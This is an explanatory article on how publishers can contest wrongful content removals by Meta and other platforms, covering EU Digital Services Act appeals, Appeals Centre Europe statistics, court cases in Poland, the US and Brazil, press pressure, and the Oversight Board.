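Article 20 also requires that complaints be free and that the platform handle them in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner". If a complaint gives the platform sufficient grounds to conclude that the removal was wrong, it must reverse the removal without undue delay. Either way, it must send a reasoned decision and mention the other remedies, including the dispute bodies certified under Article 21. Most small companies are exempt from these rules.

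The most valuable protection for accurate material is that platforms can't decide complaints by automated means alone, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions. This rule applies only to complaints, so software can still make the original decision by itself if the platform discloses this in the statement of reasons.

The wording doesn't specify how much the supervising person has to do. A moderator who glances at a language model's recommendation and clicks "confirm" might satisfy it, although few people would call that diligent. The article also doesn't define "timely" as a number of days. A complainant can still ask the platform to confirm that a person considered the evidence, and keep the reply for a later challenge.

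The act protects users based in the EU. A Somali journalist who runs a Facebook page from Stockholm has these rights, but a colleague in Hargeisa, Somaliland, doesn't. Outside the EU, publishers often have only the appeal procedure the platform chooses to offer.

### Eight reviews and an unread appeal

Somaliland is a self-declared republic that most of the world regards as part of Somalia. In January 2025, the Somaliland freelance news page missing from Meta's cross-check list published four posts in Somali. Two were about the president's trips abroad and mentioned that the authorities had banned the media from covering those trips. The others covered an official ceremony and a political conference. Two users reported the page, alleging hateful conduct and a breach of the rules on dangerous organisations.

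A single human reviewer decided that the page broke the rule on hateful conduct, took it down, and removed all four posts. Nobody had reported the posts, and none of them attacked anyone. The administrator's account also received a strike. Meta later acknowledged that the first error was human but couldn't explain why the reviewer had made it. The error remained in place because of how Meta ranked and processed the appeals.

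The administrator appealed the page's removal and, separately, the removal of the posts. Each post appeal got two reviews because Meta had switched on Dynamic Multi Review, its system for repeated checks, in that queue. Six moderators carried out the eight reviews, including the original reviewer, who was assigned an appeal against their own decision. Meta upheld all four removals.

When the Board asked what had gone wrong in these eight reviews, Meta blamed moderators' "lack of concentration due to fatigue" and a fault in its review software. If a moderator stepped away and left a task open, the software could complete it automatically. It is unclear how many of the eight reviews a person finished.

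Eight wrong results in a row are very unlikely to be a coincidence. If each review had a 10% chance of being wrong and the mistakes were unrelated, all eight would be wrong about once in 100 million times. Even with a 50% chance of error, this would happen only once in 256 times. These error rates are hypothetical, and the Board tends to see the cases that went badly. The reviews probably went wrong for a shared reason, and software that records a decision when no moderator is present could be part of it.

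The appeal about the page went to a separate queue, where Meta's system never ranked it high enough for a person to read. The system eventually closed the appeal automatically, and the page stayed down. Better evidence would have made no difference, because no reviewer saw the appeal. Meta had assigned eight reviews to four posts and none to the page, even though losing the page was a much harsher penalty.

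Meta restored everything after the Oversight Board selected the case on 1 July 2025, according to Meta's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs Bundle* (2025). The page had probably been offline for months. The Board also identified ten other appeals from Somaliland over removals that Meta then admitted were mistakes, so the errors weren't confined to one page or one reviewer.

Meta held coaching sessions and planned more training. That may help moderators concentrate, but it won't stop software from closing appeals. The Board recommended that nobody review an appeal against their own decision, and added that Meta must not achieve this by closing more appeals automatically. The condition makes sense because a team with few Somali speakers could easily run out of eligible reviewers.

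If the administrator had been in the EU, closing the page appeal unread would very probably have breached Article 20, since no qualified person supervised the decision. It's less clear whether the handling of the post appeals would have breached it, because Meta had assigned people to them and Article 20 doesn't expressly forbid reviewers to judge their own decisions. But if the software completed a task while the moderator was away, it's hard to see what the moderator contributed.

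### The queue for false positives

Meta also has a system for catching its mistakes after a removal, called High-Impact False Positive Override, or HIPO. Meta told the Board in 2022 that a program gives each item in the queue a priority score, using much the same factors as cross-check's ranking, including predicted reach. Contract reviewers then check as many items as they have time for. The system can also restore an item automatically if it matches something reviewers have already cleared.

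A place in the queue doesn't guarantee a review. Suppose that 1,000 items join every day and reviewers can check 200. They won't reach an item outside the top fifth that day, and the next day 200 new items will probably go ahead of it. The item can wait indefinitely, however obvious the mistake. (The numbers are invented.)

In January 2022, the Facebook page of an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported a Taliban spokesman's announcement that schools and colleges for girls and women in Afghanistan would reopen in March. A Facebook user began to report the post but did not finish. This still triggered a classifier, which flagged the post and sent it to an Urdu-speaking reviewer. The reviewer removed it as praise for a terrorist organisation, and Meta temporarily barred the page's administrator from creating public posts.

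The newspaper appealed the next day. A second Urdu-speaking reviewer upheld the removal, and the post went into the HIPO queue, where nobody looked at it. Meta explained that the post had scored lower than other items and that the company had few reviewers for the language. In mid-2022 the queue had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers, who also had other duties, for a language with about 230 million speakers worldwide.

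Meta restored the post on 25 February, after the Board had selected the case. The classifier had only referred the post for review, and two human reviewers had made the wrong decisions. Meta's public rules allowed reporting on banned groups, but under its internal guidance, a post counted as praise if it "makes people think more positively about" one of them. A neutral report that the Taliban would let girls go to school could easily have that effect. The guidance also didn't define reporting. The fault therefore lay partly in the guidance, and two more reviewers following it might well have agreed with the first two.

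The low priority score is harder to excuse. The Board thought that a news outlet's report on a matter of public interest should have ranked high enough for another review. Only about 300 people had seen the post, which may have lowered its predicted reach and therefore its score. If so, the queue favours large accounts, as cross-check's ranking does. Publishers can't do much about this, since Meta's systems place items in the queue automatically.

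### Banned accounts and automated replies

In late April 2026, an AI system at Meta flagged as fraudulent three job advertisements on the Facebook page of Gazeta de Vargem Grande, a small Brazilian newspaper. Meta suspended the page, which dated from 2011 and had 45,000 followers. The newspaper's management said it had checked the vacancies with the companies before publishing them, which would mean the system was wrong to flag them.

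Meta's customer support had resolved two similar suspensions for the newspaper. LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine* reports that this time the editors couldn't reach anyone. They sued, and on 26 May a judge ordered Meta to restore the page within five days, but the page was still offline weeks later. Meta told LatAm Journalism Review that it doesn't comment on ongoing cases.

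CTRL+Z, a non-profit that campaigns against harm by technology companies, has counted 154 complaints from news outlets and journalists about suspended or blocked accounts, 97 in 2025 and 57 in 2026. If the count runs to early July 2026, the pace has risen only slightly, so the figures don't show that Meta's switch to language models made things much worse for these journalists. The tally is preliminary and excludes anyone who didn't complain. CTRL+Z has also documented 42 complaints about decisions that platforms reversed on appeal.

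Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, has written that banned users often find the appeal mechanisms "opaque, impractical or unavailable" (quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI*, 2026). Some people who commented on the Board's June case had their appeals refused within moments. AARP describes a user who had to turn her face from side to side in front of her phone's camera, apparently to prove her identity, and was refused by email within minutes.

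Within minutes of appealing, Ault, the Toronto user, learned that her case was closed and that she couldn't appeal again, SmarterArticles reports. She then paid for a Meta subscription that she believed would include human support, but got another chatbot, which closed her ticket. The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026) reports that she still hadn't reached a person five days after losing her accounts.

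A refusal within minutes suggests that software made the decision, but human moderators can be just as quick. A slower answer, like the one Hanson waited a week for, isn't necessarily more careful. Users can't tell from the timing whether anyone considered their evidence, so the EU's requirement of a reasoned decision is useful.

Bans can also cut people off from health information that nobody has objected to. *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* (Knowles, 2026) reports on four account holders who said Meta had falsely accused them of endangering children. One of them, Natalie Martinez, a mother near Chicago, couldn't contact the diabetes support group she used for her daughter.

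Meta generally answers that its AI tools make fewer mistakes than people do. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how often wrongly banned users get the mistake corrected. In March 2026, Meta said that people would "continue to play a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts. This doesn't commit Meta to having a person read every appeal, and the company could arguably keep its word by having staff oversee a system that automatically refuses most appeals.

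Meta also reported that most people who gave feedback on its support assistant had a positive experience. The assistant answers questions about removals, but it also resets passwords and changes privacy settings, so very few of the satisfied users may have lost an account. A conversation with the assistant may not count as an appeal, so banned users should probably ask it for the appeal form, submit the form and save the confirmation before arguing their case in the chat.

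The Board objected in June that an appeal is ineffective if it repeats the same automated process with the same inputs. New evidence at least changes the inputs, and sometimes it matters more than anything in the disputed post. Emília Bizzotto, a Brazilian journalist, lost her Instagram account twice after someone hacked it and allegedly used it to distribute illegal content. If so, the content did break the rules, and her best argument was that she hadn't posted it. She regained the account on 6 July 2026, after a long court battle and questions from LatAm Journalism Review.

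## Taking the case to a dispute body, a court or the press

Meta restored Bizzotto's account after a lawsuit and questions from a news outlet, so it's hard to tell which of them persuaded the company. Users in the EU can also go to a dispute body, an independent organisation certified under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act to review platforms' decisions. Meta's users can apply to the Oversight Board as well. The table compares these routes for a publisher whose accurate material has been removed.

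| Route | Who can use it | Cost to the user | Time | Binding? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU dispute body | Users in the EU | Free at the largest body described below | About two months | No | Usually a win by default; about an even chance if the body sees the removed post |
| European court | Anyone with a claim under national law | Legal fees | Months for an emergency order, years for a final judgment | Yes | Some wins, often too late |
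| US court | Anyone who can afford it | Legal fees | Months or years | Yes | Probably dismissal |
| Brazil's electoral court | Election campaigns | Legal fees | Days | Yes | Orders backed by large fines |
| Press or lawyer's letter | Anyone, but mainly people with contacts or a following | Nothing, or a lawyer's fee | Hours to months | No | Often quick for well-known accounts, unpredictable for others |

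A publisher can try several of these at once. Article 21 leaves users free to go to court at any stage.

### How an Article 21 dispute works

Users can choose any certified body that handles their platform and kind of dispute, even one in another EU country. In April 2025 Poland still had no authority that could certify a dispute body, according to EDRi's *Six years in court fighting against arbitrary censorship* (2025), an article by the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon. Polish users went abroad instead, and Appeals Centre Europe received more eligible disputes from Poland than from any other country, according to its *Transparency Report* for November 2024 to August 2025. The centre is a non-profit certified in Ireland, and it started with a grant from the trust that funds the Oversight Board.

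Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 describes the procedure:

1. The user fills in a free online form, available in seven languages, within six months of the platform's decision.
2. The centre checks whether it can take the case. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and since March 2026 it has also accepted disputes about warning screens and demotion. It doesn't handle copyright, impersonation or hacked accounts.
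3. The centre asks the platform for the removed post or, if the platform suspended an account, for the last post that led to the suspension.
4. If the material arrives, the centre's staff judge whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. If it hasn't arrived after 30 days, the centre can make a default decision, which is a ruling for the user because the platform didn't supply the disputed material.
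5. The centre sends its decision to both sides. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to obey.

Under the exclusions in the second step, an EU newsroom that lost its channel to bogus copyright claims, as Monitori did in Georgia, couldn't bring the case here. Other certified bodies, such as User Rights in Germany, set their own scope, so one body may accept a dispute that another turns away.

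The centre took 65 days on average to decide. At that pace, someone who disputed the removal of a breast cancer awareness post on 5 October would get an answer around 9 December. That is within the 90 days Article 21 allows for ordinary disputes, and very complex ones can take longer.

Users have won disputes over the removal of accurate health information and news. In March 2025 a user in Poland challenged Facebook's removal of an image of someone checking for testicular cancer. Meta's nudity rule has an exception for self-examination, and the centre recommended restoring the image behind a warning screen. It also ruled for a Facebook group in Cyprus, because Meta's rule on restricted goods lets people discuss the medical merits of prescription drugs. In other successful disputes, platforms had removed news reports merely for mentioning a terrorist organisation. In all of these cases the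 platform misapplied a rule that allowed the material. The centre judges the decision rather than how the platform reached it, so it's unclear whether software or people made the mistakes.

### Reading the overturn rate

Between April 2025 and March 2026 the centre received over 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made over 10,200 decisions. It saw the disputed material in nearly 3,000 of those cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

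Users won 88% of the time if default decisions count as wins. The centre counted defaults this way in its first report when it said that more than three-quarters of its decisions had overturned the platform, although about half of all its decisions were defaults. In the next report, defaults rose to 72% of decisions. A default decision shows that the platform didn't hand over the post, but it isn't evidence that the post was accurate or that the platform was wrong to remove it.

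The 59% is a better figure, but it comes mostly from cases about a different problem. In nearly three-quarters of the centre's cases, the user wanted someone else's post taken down, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of those. Davies's news article *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* also led with hate speech that platforms had failed to remove. Where platforms had removed a post, the centre disagreed with them in 52% of nearly 600 cases.

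Even the 52% isn't the share of all removals that are wrong, because people are more likely to dispute a removal when they think they have a good case. It also isn't a user's chance of winning on the merits, because about two-thirds of the centre's nearly 1,800 decisions about removed content were defaults. Out of every six people who got a decision, roughly four won by default, one won after a review and one lost.

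The platforms pay the centre a fee for each dispute it decides, so it has a reason to want more disputes, and a reputation for siding with users would probably attract them. But users lost almost half of the removal cases it reviewed, which suggests that it doesn't simply rule in their favour.

Users who dispute account suspensions fare much worse. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes and decided fewer than 150 of them on the material, disagreeing with the platform in 35% of those. Over 4,600 of the eligible disputes concerned Facebook and Instagram, and Meta supplied content in fewer than 100. The 35% therefore comes from a small group of cases that depended on what the platforms supplied.

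The centre blames poor cooperation by platforms, which sometimes told it that they couldn't find the content or sent only the short biography from the user's profile. That complaint is fair, but the centre's procedure may also be part of the problem. Most of the suspended users had supposedly broken rules about accounts rather than posts. If a platform suspends a newspaper's page for "inauthentic behaviour", as Meta did to the *Romanian Tribune*, there may be no last offending post to send. Reviewing such a decision would require the login records or other data that made the administrators look fake.

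A platform also loses little by withholding material. It can ignore the resulting ruling, which contains no reasoning about the post for it to answer. If the disputed post is still online, the centre can view it through the user's link, but it can't do this once the platform has deleted the post.

### Which rule the platform cited

The chances of winning depend heavily on the rule. The next table covers removals that the centre reviewed, leaving out default decisions.

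| Rule | Removals reviewed | Overturned | Accurate material it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 100 | 65% | Information about medicines |
| Dangerous organisations and individuals | 36 | 61% | Reports on armed groups |
| Violence and crime | 20 | 60% | Court and conflict reporting |
| Fraud and scams | 33 | 58% | Genuine job advertisements |
| Suicide and self-harm | 18 | 56% | Prevention advice |
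| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 229 | 48% | Cancer awareness, anatomy |
| Hate speech | 77 | 45% | Quotations, historical documents |
| Misinformation | 12 | 0% | Disputed health claims |

These rates cover all posts under each rule, not only journalism or health information. Restricted goods can include animals as well as drugs, and the centre's first report mentions animal adoption posts that platforms had wrongly removed. The nudity cases include artistic photographs. The 65% is somewhat encouraging for a clinic that has lost a post about abortion pills, but its chances could be higher or lower.

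The platforms almost certainly won all 12 cases in the misinformation row, though the centre's chart shows only a single figure for this rule and does not make clear who won. The chart lists rules by how often the platform lost, and misinformation comes last. If the platforms had lost all 12, the overturned removals on the chart would add up to 309, but the totals for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which account for nearly all the cases, add up to only 306.

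Twelve cases are too few to show that such disputes are hopeless. If platforms lost one in five, they would win 12 in a row about 7% of the time. If they lost 52%, as they did across all removals, that would happen about once in 6,700 times, so a misinformation dispute looks much less promising than the average one. The centre also sided with the platform in 69% of disputes about alleged misinformation that had stayed up. Platforms may apply these rules well, or the centre may be reluctant to second-guess them on questions of fact. Either way, a medical publisher accused of misinformation should put the scientific evidence and the exact wording of the rule into its dispute, rather than rely on its reputation.

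### Whether platforms comply

Nobody outside the platforms knows how often they carry out these decisions, and Appeals Centre Europe still doesn't get consistent data from them. The largest group of cases with a known outcome came from three civil society organisations, which sent the centre disputes about hateful posts. The centre issued more than 1,000 decisions after reviewing the content. It ruled against the platform in 68% of them, so around 700 decisions called for a post to come down. The centre knows of only a handful that platforms implemented. In the other cases, the platforms either rejected the decision or didn't reply.

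Those decisions asked platforms to delete posts, and platforms may be more willing to restore a post than to delete one. Facebook restored the Cypriot group. In March 2026 Meta restored a Czech photographer's nude picture, about three months after the photographer disputed its removal, and TikTok reinstated the account of a user in Romania. But the centre chose which examples to publish, so they don't show how often platforms restore what they removed.

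A reviewed decision is probably still worth having, because an independent reviewer has seen the post and applied the platform's own rules. It could help in court or persuade a reporter that the complaint is sound. A default decision helps less, because the platform can truthfully reply that nobody has found the removal wrong.

### Courts in Europe

A court can order a platform to restore material and fine it for refusing. In Europe, users can argue that the platform broke its contract with them, and courts can strike out unfair terms in that contract. In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook's terms for removing hate speech were invalid, because they didn't guarantee users notice of a removal and a chance to respond. The court accepted that Facebook could ban lawful speech, but only with a fair procedure.

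Users can also rely on fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. This is harder, because such rights mainly restrain governments, so a court has to explain why they should affect a dispute between a user and a company. Courts sometimes accept that they should. In 2019, for example, a German court made Facebook restore a blocked political page to protect political equality (Savarese, 2026, *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally*).

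A Polish case about health information shows how long this route can take. The Civil Society Drug Policy Initiative (SIN) teaches people about the harms of drugs and helps those who use them. In 2018 Facebook deleted SIN's page and group, saying they broke the Community Standards, without warning or a clear explanation. SIN sued in May 2019, represented for free by Wardyński & Partners, whose *Civil Society Drug Policy Initiative (SIN) v Meta* describes the case.

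Within two months the Warsaw court issued an interim injunction that barred Facebook from removing SIN's other pages, accounts and posts while the case continued. Facebook challenged the injunction, which became final only in 2021, according to EDRi's *Who will not be blocked by Facebook?* (2021). The injunction protected SIN's later publications but did not restore what Facebook had already deleted.

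On 13 March 2024, the court ordered Meta to restore the blocked content and apologise publicly. It found that Meta had infringed SIN's personal interests by removing the material without giving reasons or a real opportunity to appeal. In Polish law, these interests include an organisation's reputation and, in the court's view, its freedom of expression. Meta argued that its terms required Polish users to sue in Ireland. The court rejected this partly because the clause was introduced after the removal, and partly because it was unfair to make a user litigate abroad in a foreign language.

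Meta appealed, again disputing the court's jurisdiction. In May 2025, seven years after the removal, the material was still offline. Panoptykon, which supported SIN's lawsuit, reasonably concludes that courts are too slow and expensive for most users. The injunction was the most useful thing SIN won in that time. A publisher that goes to court should probably ask for one at the start, covering the deleted material as well as future posts.

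The judgment was about procedure and didn't depend on a finding that each of SIN's posts complied with Facebook's drug rules. It's unclear whether software or a person decided to delete them. A platform that gave full reasons and a proper appeal would have a better defence, even if it had misjudged the posts. EU law now requires platforms to provide a statement of reasons and an internal complaint process, which could make the procedural argument harder to win against platforms that comply. Panoptykon reports that Meta still gives users only generic explanations, so the argument hasn't weakened yet.

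### Courts in the United States

American publishers face two legal obstacles that European ones mostly don't. First, the First Amendment protects speech only against the government. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by PragerU, a conservative media organisation, that YouTube had violated its free speech rights by restricting its videos, because YouTube is a private company. Second, platforms can use the First Amendment to defend themselves. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court indicated that choosing which posts to include in a curated feed is expression, much as a newspaper's choice of articles is. A court that ordered a platform to carry an article might therefore violate the platform's rights.

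The second obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of other people's posts, and judges have often applied this to decisions to take posts down. A separate provision protects removals a platform makes in good faith because it considers material objectionable. A platform can therefore often get a lawsuit dismissed before it has to disclose why its system removed anything.

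Contract claims have somewhat better prospects, because a company that makes a specific promise to a user may have to keep it. But platforms' terms usually reserve broad powers to remove content, so users rarely have such a promise to enforce. If an official pressured the platform, the publisher may have a stronger claim against the official, since the First Amendment binds the government.

Automation could weaken the first obstacle. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform is still making an expressive choice when it lets a large language model decide what counts as hateful. The question was hypothetical in 2024, but Meta's use of LLM reviewers has since made it practical. Barrett didn't answer it, and her opinion doesn't bind other courts. Even if a court decided that a model's removals weren't the platform's speech, Section 230 could still defeat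 the lawsuit.

### Emergency orders in Brazil

Brazil's electoral court acted much faster than the court in Warsaw. On 23 September 2026 Meta briefly stopped President Lula's campaign page from running political advertisements, telling the campaign only that some of its activities broke the rules. The same day it took down Revelando Brasil, an Instagram profile that had just published a viral video about alleged links between Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, and political scandals. Martins (2026) reports in *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* that Meta later reversed both decisions, the first after Lula's party appealed to the company.

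After further complaints about restrictions, the campaign went to the Superior Electoral Court on 10 October. Five days later the court ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. On 19 October it found Meta's response insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove it had complied, according to Wallace. The next day Meta responded with its promise of human review within two hours.

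A newsroom would want this kind of protection during an election, but it covered only the advertising accounts of two campaigns. It wouldn't have helped Revelando Brasil, whose video was much closer to journalism than a campaign advertisement is.

Meta also offered technical explanations for the problems. One fault had frozen view counts on Instagram videos in more than 100 countries, and another had disrupted an advertising tool for a day, according to Savarese (2026), in *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil after electoral court*. A fault that widespread is some evidence against a plot to influence one election. But the two faults don't account for every complaint, and Meta didn't explain why its systems had recommended Bolsonaro's channels to users, which the court had ruled illegal.

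On 10 November, 16 days after Lula won the runoff, the court fined Meta 7.5 million reais, or about $1.3 million. The fine covers three days at 500,000 reais and six days at 1 million. Hughes (2026) reports in *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3 million for failing to comply with court orders* that the court cited delays, incomplete information and data that was difficult to verify. The court found no evidence so far that Meta had tried to influence the result, and said such a finding would need compelling evidence of intent and full proceedings. Macia (2026) reports in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas* that the judge in charge of the case also rejected a further penalty for disrespecting the court.

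The emergency order got Meta to assign human reviewers within days but didn't establish why the restrictions had happened. Only Meta had the relevant records, and the court couldn't fully check what the company gave it. The fine is also small for Meta, whose revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, or $1.3 million about every three and a half minutes.

Ordinary Brazilian publishers have much less leverage. A local judge ordered Meta to restore the page that Gazeta de Vargem Grande, a small newspaper, had lost over three job advertisements. The daily fine was 500 reais, a thousandth of the electoral court's starting figure, so ignoring the order for a year would cost Meta about $35,000. Luã Cruz, the litigation director of CTRL+Z, told LatAm Journalism Review that Meta often complies only after higher courts get involved and the fines make ignoring the order too expensive. CTRL+Z isn't neutral, but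 the newspaper's experience is consistent with his account.

A separate lawsuit may do more for journalists. Oliveira (2026) reports in *Ministério Público encurrala Meta para barrar bloqueios e restrições nas eleições* that Brazil's federal prosecutors sued Meta in Rio Grande do Sul on 21 October and asked for an urgent order. According to Maia (2026), in *MPF entra com ação para Meta não barrar perfis de estudantes, jornalistas*, the suit seeks the immediate restoration of suspended accounts, including those of journalists, students and social movements. Nery (2026) reports in *MPF pede à Justiça que Meta restaure contas suspensas durante período eleitoral* that the suit cites more than 1,000 cases of disproportionate moderation and asks for human review, with a fine of 500,000 reais per account if Meta disobeys.

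The prosecutors drew on a complaint by CTRL+Z and three other groups about blocked content that supported Lula or criticised Bolsonaro, so their cases aren't a neutral sample of Meta's mistakes. But a small newsroom doesn't have to pay a lawyer in a collective lawsuit, and Meta would find a fine of 500,000 reais for one account much harder to ignore than 500 reais a day.

### Publicity and lawyers' letters

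Publicity can get an account or video restored faster than a court can. No Kings and Bisan Owda, the journalist in Gaza, regained their accounts within hours, and TikTok reinstated Full Fact's video within days of the charity publishing its complaint.

The likely reason is that a public complaint reaches different people. An appeal enters a queue, where software may rank it too low for anyone to read. A reporter's question goes to the press office, which has to find out what happened before it can answer, so somebody with authority looks at the account. This would also explain why a lawyer's letter can work in the United States, as it seems to have done for the *Romanian Tribune*, even though a lawsuit might well fail. Once a company's lawyers see that a removal was a mistake, correcting it costs much less than defending it.

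Publicity can seem more effective than it is, because a platform may already be correcting an error when the story appears, and an outlet whose plea gets no response has less to report. The two Brazilian cases are useful to compare because LatAm Journalism Review covered both. Bizzotto, who works in television, had a little over 8,000 Instagram followers and got her account back. Gazeta de Vargem Grande, which had 45,000 followers and a court order, was still waiting weeks after the deadline. The two cases show that neither a court order nor a large following guarantees a result, though they can't show why the outcomes differed.

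Publicity also distributes corrections unfairly. Reporters pick cases that will interest readers, which favours famous people, striking mistakes and politically convenient victims. A clinic with 800 followers that has lost a dull but accurate post about drug doses is unlikely to interest a newspaper. Some people can't safely go to the press. Someone whom Meta has wrongly accused of endangering children may not want the accusation in the news, even if the reporter explains that it was false.

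Press coverage can also let a platform fix the publicized case without fixing the cause. If a classifier has removed 500 posts for the same bad reason and a newspaper asks about one, the story ends once the platform restores that post. Reporters can make this less likely by asking how many other accounts the same fault affected and whether the platform has restored those too.

A small publisher can get more attention by working with a press-freedom group, a trade association or a medical charity, which may already have a contact at the platform. Several similar cases also make a better story than one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's collection of nearly 100 abortion-related submissions gave individual clinics an audience they wouldn't have had alone. It makes sense to give a reporter the same file used for the internal complaint, with the notice, the post, the relevant exception and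 the dates of each appeal. Accusing the platform of deliberate censorship is riskier, because the evidence seldom supports it and the platform can answer the accusation instead of explaining the removal.

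## What the Oversight Board can correct

Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads who have lost an appeal to Meta can take the removed post to the Oversight Board. Meta has committed to restoring a post if the Board rules that it should, a promise no platform has made to the European dispute bodies. But the Board takes very few cases, and it can only advise Meta about the rules and software that caused the mistake.

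### Who runs it

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Meta picked the first co-chairs, and together they chose the other founding members. The Board now selects its own new members, and the trustees who manage its money formally appoint them. Members serve fixed terms. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years published in December 2025, puts the membership at 21.

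Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already committed because it dislikes a ruling, but it can decline to commit more. In May 2026 Meta promised enough to keep the Board running through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), but the Board didn't disclose the amount. Two years earlier Meta had committed at least $30 million a year for three years.

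### From appeal to decision

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 558,235 appeals that year, a third more than in 2023, and 65 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. This ratio only approximates a user's chance of being heard, because one decision can cover several posts and Meta refers a few cases itself, but it shows that most people who appeal don't get a decision.

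Among users who wanted their own posts restored, 17.7% were contesting removals under Meta's nudity rule and 7.4% under its restricted goods rule. Meta often removes health information under these two rules, though most of the appeals were probably about other content. Only 3% of all cases came from sub-Saharan Africa. Given Meta's record in Somaliland and Ethiopia, it is unlikely that the company makes so few mistakes in the region. Many users there may not know that the Board exists.

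The Board issues three kinds of decision about posts.

| Decision | When the Board uses it | How it works | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The case deserves an in-depth review | Public comments, full reasoning and usually recommendations | 32 |
| Summary | Meta admits its mistake once the Board raises the case | A panel of members approves it, without public comments, and it sets no precedent | 31 |
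| Expedited | The post has urgent consequences, such as violence after an election | The Board decides within 30 days of accepting the case | 2 |

All three bind Meta, but only on the posts in question. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days to a recommendation about a rule, a classifier or an appeal form, but it can decline to follow it. Meta can also ask for a policy advisory opinion, as it did about cross-check, and can reject the advice.

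In a summary case, the Board asks Meta about an appeal, someone at Meta looks again at the wrongly removed post, and Meta restores it before the Board rules. The user mainly gains a competent review, which Meta's own appeal system should have provided. Nearly half of the Board's 2024 decisions were in summary cases.

The Board has said that its focus on elections influenced which cases it chose in 2024. A publisher probably improves its chances of being chosen by explaining how the removal of its post fits a wider problem, for instance by naming other newsrooms that lost similar posts. Accuracy alone won't distinguish its appeal from thousands of others.

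### The Oromo Liberation Front posts

In June 2025 the Oromo Liberation Front (OLF), a legal political party in Ethiopia, announced that it had regained its head office in the capital, Addis Ababa. Two Facebook users shared the party's press release with captions in Oromo. Meta removed both posts under its policy on dangerous organisations. The users appealed to the Board, pointing out that Ethiopia's electoral authority recognises the party.

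The OLF's history helps explain the confusion. The OLF fought the Ethiopian government for years, and the government listed it as a terrorist group until 2018, when its leaders returned from exile. Its armed wing refused to disarm, split from the party and kept fighting, and Ethiopia listed this faction as terrorist in 2021. When the Board raised the two appeals, Meta established that the posts concerned the party and not a similarly named organisation that Meta bans, presumably the faction, and restored them.

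The Oversight Board's *Press Release by the Oromo Liberation Front* (2026) calls this "continued careless enforcement". It doesn't specify whether software or a person removed the posts, and neither does Meta's *Press Release By The Oromo Liberation Front* (2026), which mentions only an "initial review". If software matched the names, Meta needs to fix the matching to prevent another mistake. If a reviewer confused the two groups, clearer guidance and more knowledge of Ethiopian politics would help more. In either case, the rule wasn't at fault, and the users didn't need an exception for news reporting, because the policy didn't apply to the party.

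Users can't check whether Meta has banned an organisation. In its earliest decisions, the Board asked Meta to publish its list of banned organisations, and Meta refused. In November 2024 the company explained how it adds and removes organisations, but it still hasn't published how many are on the list at each level of severity. Someone who shares an OLF press release therefore has to argue that the party isn't banned without being able to see the list.

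The Board published its decision on 24 February 2026, about eight months after the party's announcement. Meta replied the next day that it had removed the posts in error and had since reinstated them, and that it would provide no further updates. Meta didn't mention any change to prevent the same confusion. Because this was a summary decision, the Board made no new recommendations, but it pressed several earlier ones.

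### The missing audit

In its breast cancer decision of January 2021, the Board recommended that Meta "continuously analyze a statistically representative sample of automated content removal decisions", reverse the mistakes and learn from them.

Such an audit would find errors that appeals miss. Suppose that software removes 100,000 posts a month and is wrong about 3,000 of them, including 600 that contain the same medical phrase. If few of those 600 users appeal, nobody may notice the pattern. A random sample of 1,000 removals would contain about 30 mistakes, around six of them involving the phrase, and a careful auditor could well spot what they had in common. (The numbers are invented.)

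Meta combined this recommendation with another from the same case, about detecting text on images. It improved the text detection and reported on that, but didn't address the audit. According to its *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, the Oversight Board grades a response by whether it addresses every part of the recommendation, gives a timeline and commits to action. Meta's response got the lowest grade, "not comprehensive", which means it met at most one of these criteria.

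The Board's tracker nevertheless listed the audit as something Meta said it had done or already did, but for which it had published no evidence. Later, in the OLF decision, the Board wrote that Meta had not addressed the recommendation. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026), a public table updated on 7 August, lists the recommendation on text detection as "complete". Its breast cancer entries do not include one for the audit.

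In response to a 2024 recommendation about its policy on dangerous organisations, Meta told the Board that it audits the accuracy of its moderation, but it refused to publish the methods. So the disagreement is at least partly about disclosure. A private audit can help Meta correct mistakes, but an Ethiopian newsroom can't use it to find out whether the OLF error was rare. In 2021, Meta also refused to publish fuller error rates for this policy by region and language, which would have been the most relevant figures.

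As worded, the audit would cover only automated removals, so it would have missed the OLF posts if a person took them down. That gap should shrink as Meta hands more reviews to language models, whose decisions the audit would cover. Testing a model before it goes live, as Meta says it does, isn't a substitute for the audit, because news events and rules change afterwards.

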